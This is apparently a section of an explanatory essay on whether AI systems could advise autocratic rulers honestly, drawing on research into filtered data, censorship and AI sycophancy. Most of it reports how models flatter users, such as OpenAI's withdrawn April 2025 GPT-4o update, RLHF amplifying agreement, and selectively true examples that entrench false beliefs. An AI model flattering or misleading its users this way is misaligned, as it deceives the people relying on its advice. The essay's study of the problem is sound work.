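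A ruler can also question a language model in ways that would not work on a minister. A long-serving minister already knows the ruler's opinions, even if the ruler tries to hide them, whereas a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last. The ruler could tell one copy that he favours an invasion and another that he opposes it, then ask both for the chance of success. If one answers 80 percent and the other 35, he knows that his own opinion is shaping the advice.

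### Learning from reports that officials have filtered

An AI model trained on officials' reports will miss the problems that officials leave out. Suppose 20 percent of a country's new dams have serious faults, and officials record half of the faulty dams as sound. From 1,000 records, a model would estimate a fault rate of 10 percent, give or take about 2 points. From 100,000 records, it would still estimate 10 percent, but give or take only 0.2 points, so the extra data would make the wrong answer look more certain. Honest engineers who inspected 100 dams at random would find a rate of about 20 percent, give or take 8 points, which is less precise but closer to the truth.

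If the ruler knew that his officials hid half the faults everywhere, he could double the reported number, but frightened officials probably hide more than others do. Suppose 30 percent of the dams in one province are faulty, but its governor is feared and his staff hide four faults in five. The model learns a rate of 6 percent for that province. In a second province, only 10 percent are faulty and the staff report them all, so inspectors following the model's estimates go to the second province.

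Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in their 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion* that officials will falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that machine learning cannot solve this political problem. They were answering the historian Yuval Harari, who thought AI might turn the concentration of information in autocracies into an advantage. Farrell (2023) restates the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*.

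They also argued that algorithms can reinforce a state's errors, for example when a system learns from arrest records to identify dissidents. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police happen to have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the system sends 60 percent of the police to the first district, they will make about 60 percent of the next year's arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the old. Democracies make this mistake too, but people there can protest or go to court. Farrell describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", not proven results.

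Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, add that censorship and propaganda make the text available for training more uniform. People also censor themselves. In a separate study, Eddie Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. According to Farrell, training on more censored posts barely improved an AI censor, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. A ruler most needs to know what people think during a crisis, but according to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really think.

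Foreign posts only partly fill the gap, because people abroad discuss politics differently. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that users under censorship also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to avoid detection. Yang tested how well a machine censors, so his results are only indirect evidence about how well one would advise. But a machine that reported on public opinion would have to learn from much the same posts.

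Even with honest data, somebody has to decide how alarming a report must be before it reaches the ruler. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for systems that predict threats to a regime, since a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses real threats. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports describe a real danger. At a low threshold, the system might flag 90 of them along with 999 harmless reports, far too many for a ruler to read. At a high threshold, it might flag 40 real dangers and 50 harmless reports, and he would never see the other 60 real dangers. An official who wanted to spare the ruler bad news could do so by raising the threshold, without altering any reports.

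### How training rewards agreement

*AI sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers trace much of it to training on human approval. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and the developer uses their choices to build a scoring system, then adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement, much as Prendergast's boss pays for reports that match his guess.

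*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this training can strengthen a slight preference. In the paper's model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that before this training, the model would agree with a user's false claim 30 percent of the time and correct it 70 percent of the time. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 if the judges prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, and divides them by 1.5 if the judges prefer the correction that often.

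| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with the false claim if judges lean towards agreement | Agrees if judges lean towards correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

The same method can therefore train a model to flatter or to advise frankly, depending on what the judges reward. Shapira and colleagues found that scores favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score. Training that rewards agreement has a smaller effect when the model rarely accepted the falsehood beforehand. If it agreed 1 percent of the time before training, the strongest training in the table would raise this to only 7 percent.

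### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

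Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those results over its testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

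### How far models flatter, and what it does to people

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary models flatter too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer of an online forum post in 51 percent of cases where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

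In one experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Afterward, those who had talked to a flattering version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, than those who had talked to a franker one. They also trusted the flattering version more and rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. In another experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A ruler who turns to a machine because it seems to have no motives might therefore be particularly easy to mislead.

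An AI assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three were even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If an assistant then offers 8-10-12, the example is true, but it also fits their guess and so doesn't show them that the guess is wrong. Of those who used GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random even numbers. The GPT-5.1 users also became more confident.

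More people dropped out of the random-number group, which makes the comparison less reliable, and a number puzzle is very different from a war. Still, a ruler who asks for signs that a neighbour's army is weak could get a list of accurate ones and become surer of a mistaken plan. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a perfectly rational user of a sycophantic chatbot. They find that the user can become confident in a false belief, even if the chatbot never invents facts and the user knows it may be sycophantic.

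### Whether rank makes a machine more deferential

Ministers defer to a ruler because of what he can do to them. *When Truth Is Overridden*, a 2025 study of how models represent opinions internally, found that models gave in to a user's wrong opinion regardless of the expertise he claimed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) reached a similar result with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Varying the user's claimed expertise, or his authority over the model, changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

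Other wording had a much larger effect. When the user wrote "we think" before a wrong answer, as though the model shared his opinion, average accuracy fell from 57 to 28 percent. Confident claims also had more effect than hesitant ones. Wrong opinions affected larger models less, but all 14 models were affected to some extent.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes the finding on rank. It argues that anyone can claim to be an expert, but that models do defer when the prompt attributes a claim to a recognized authority, such as a board-certified physician. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that several authorities who agree on a wrong claim sway a model more than a single authority does. Neither result concerns rulers, but a prompt that begins with the unanimous view of the president and his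 generals would combine recognized authority with agreement among several authorities.

The ruler's staff could leave his view out of the questions they ask an AI model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. *SWAY* (2026) warns that telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. Neutral questions might work less well for a famous ruler, because the model may have learned his opinions from his published speeches. Companies have since replaced many of the models these studies tested, and newer ones may flatter less.

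### What models answer on politically controlled subjects

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models, repeating the experiment more than 100 times. According to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22 percent of the time, while no American model exceeded 10 percent. The Chinese models also evaded questions in English, which suggests their developers deliberately restricted them. Intelligibberish's *The Invisible Censor* (2026) reports that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

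When an AI system refuses to answer, the ruler can tell that something is missing, but he may believe a false answer. He could probably order a private version of the system without the filters that delete forbidden words. It would be harder to remove what the model learned from censored text or from training to avoid a subject.

Buying a foreign model would not entirely solve this. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that state-controlled media can affect models built abroad through their training text. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that used 6,051 prompts across 37 countries and included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions when researchers asked in the country's main language instead of English. A ruler who consulted an American model in his own language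 might therefore get back some of his own propaganda as if it were an outside opinion.

### Where governments use AI advice

Governments already give AI systems to their staff. Foreign Affairs reports that in December 2025 the American defence department introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. Chinese government bodies use DeepSeek and Huawei's Pangu. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, think AI is only beginning to influence decisions about whether to go to war. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders make these decisions.

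If an aide uses a model to summarize intelligence for a leader's morning briefing, the model may affect the leader's decision without his knowing. But this is different from a ruler consulting a model himself. How Xi, Putin or a similar ruler would use one, and whether he would believe it, is still conjecture.

### Who may let the machine disagree

The people who build and tune a ruler's AI adviser have careers to protect, even though the AI does not. Suppose it predicts that his invasion will fail. The engineers can leave the prediction alone and risk his anger, or adjust the model until its answer is more hopeful. The minister who knew about the leaking dam faced the same choice, but the engineers can change the model's advice more discreetly than he could soften a memorandum.

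The ruler could order his developers to let the AI system contradict him, but they would have to believe he meant it. Saddam's weapons officials doubted his order to cooperate with inspectors, even though it was sincere. Chinese developers, whose public chatbots must pass an assessment of their output, might want reassurance that such an order was sincere before they built a chatbot that criticized party policy. Foreign engineers would have less to fear, but the ruler might dismiss their model's warnings as a foreign plot, as Stalin dismissed the report from Prague.

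A ruler could make the order more credible by having a separate team test the adviser on questions whose answers he was known to dislike, and rewarding the team for every case of flattery it found. He would also have to keep his own reactions out of the training. OpenAI corrected its mistake within days partly because it had many users to learn from. If a ruler is his adviser's only user and likes being flattered, he will rate it highly, and an engineer who wants to restore the franker version will have to explain the reason to him.
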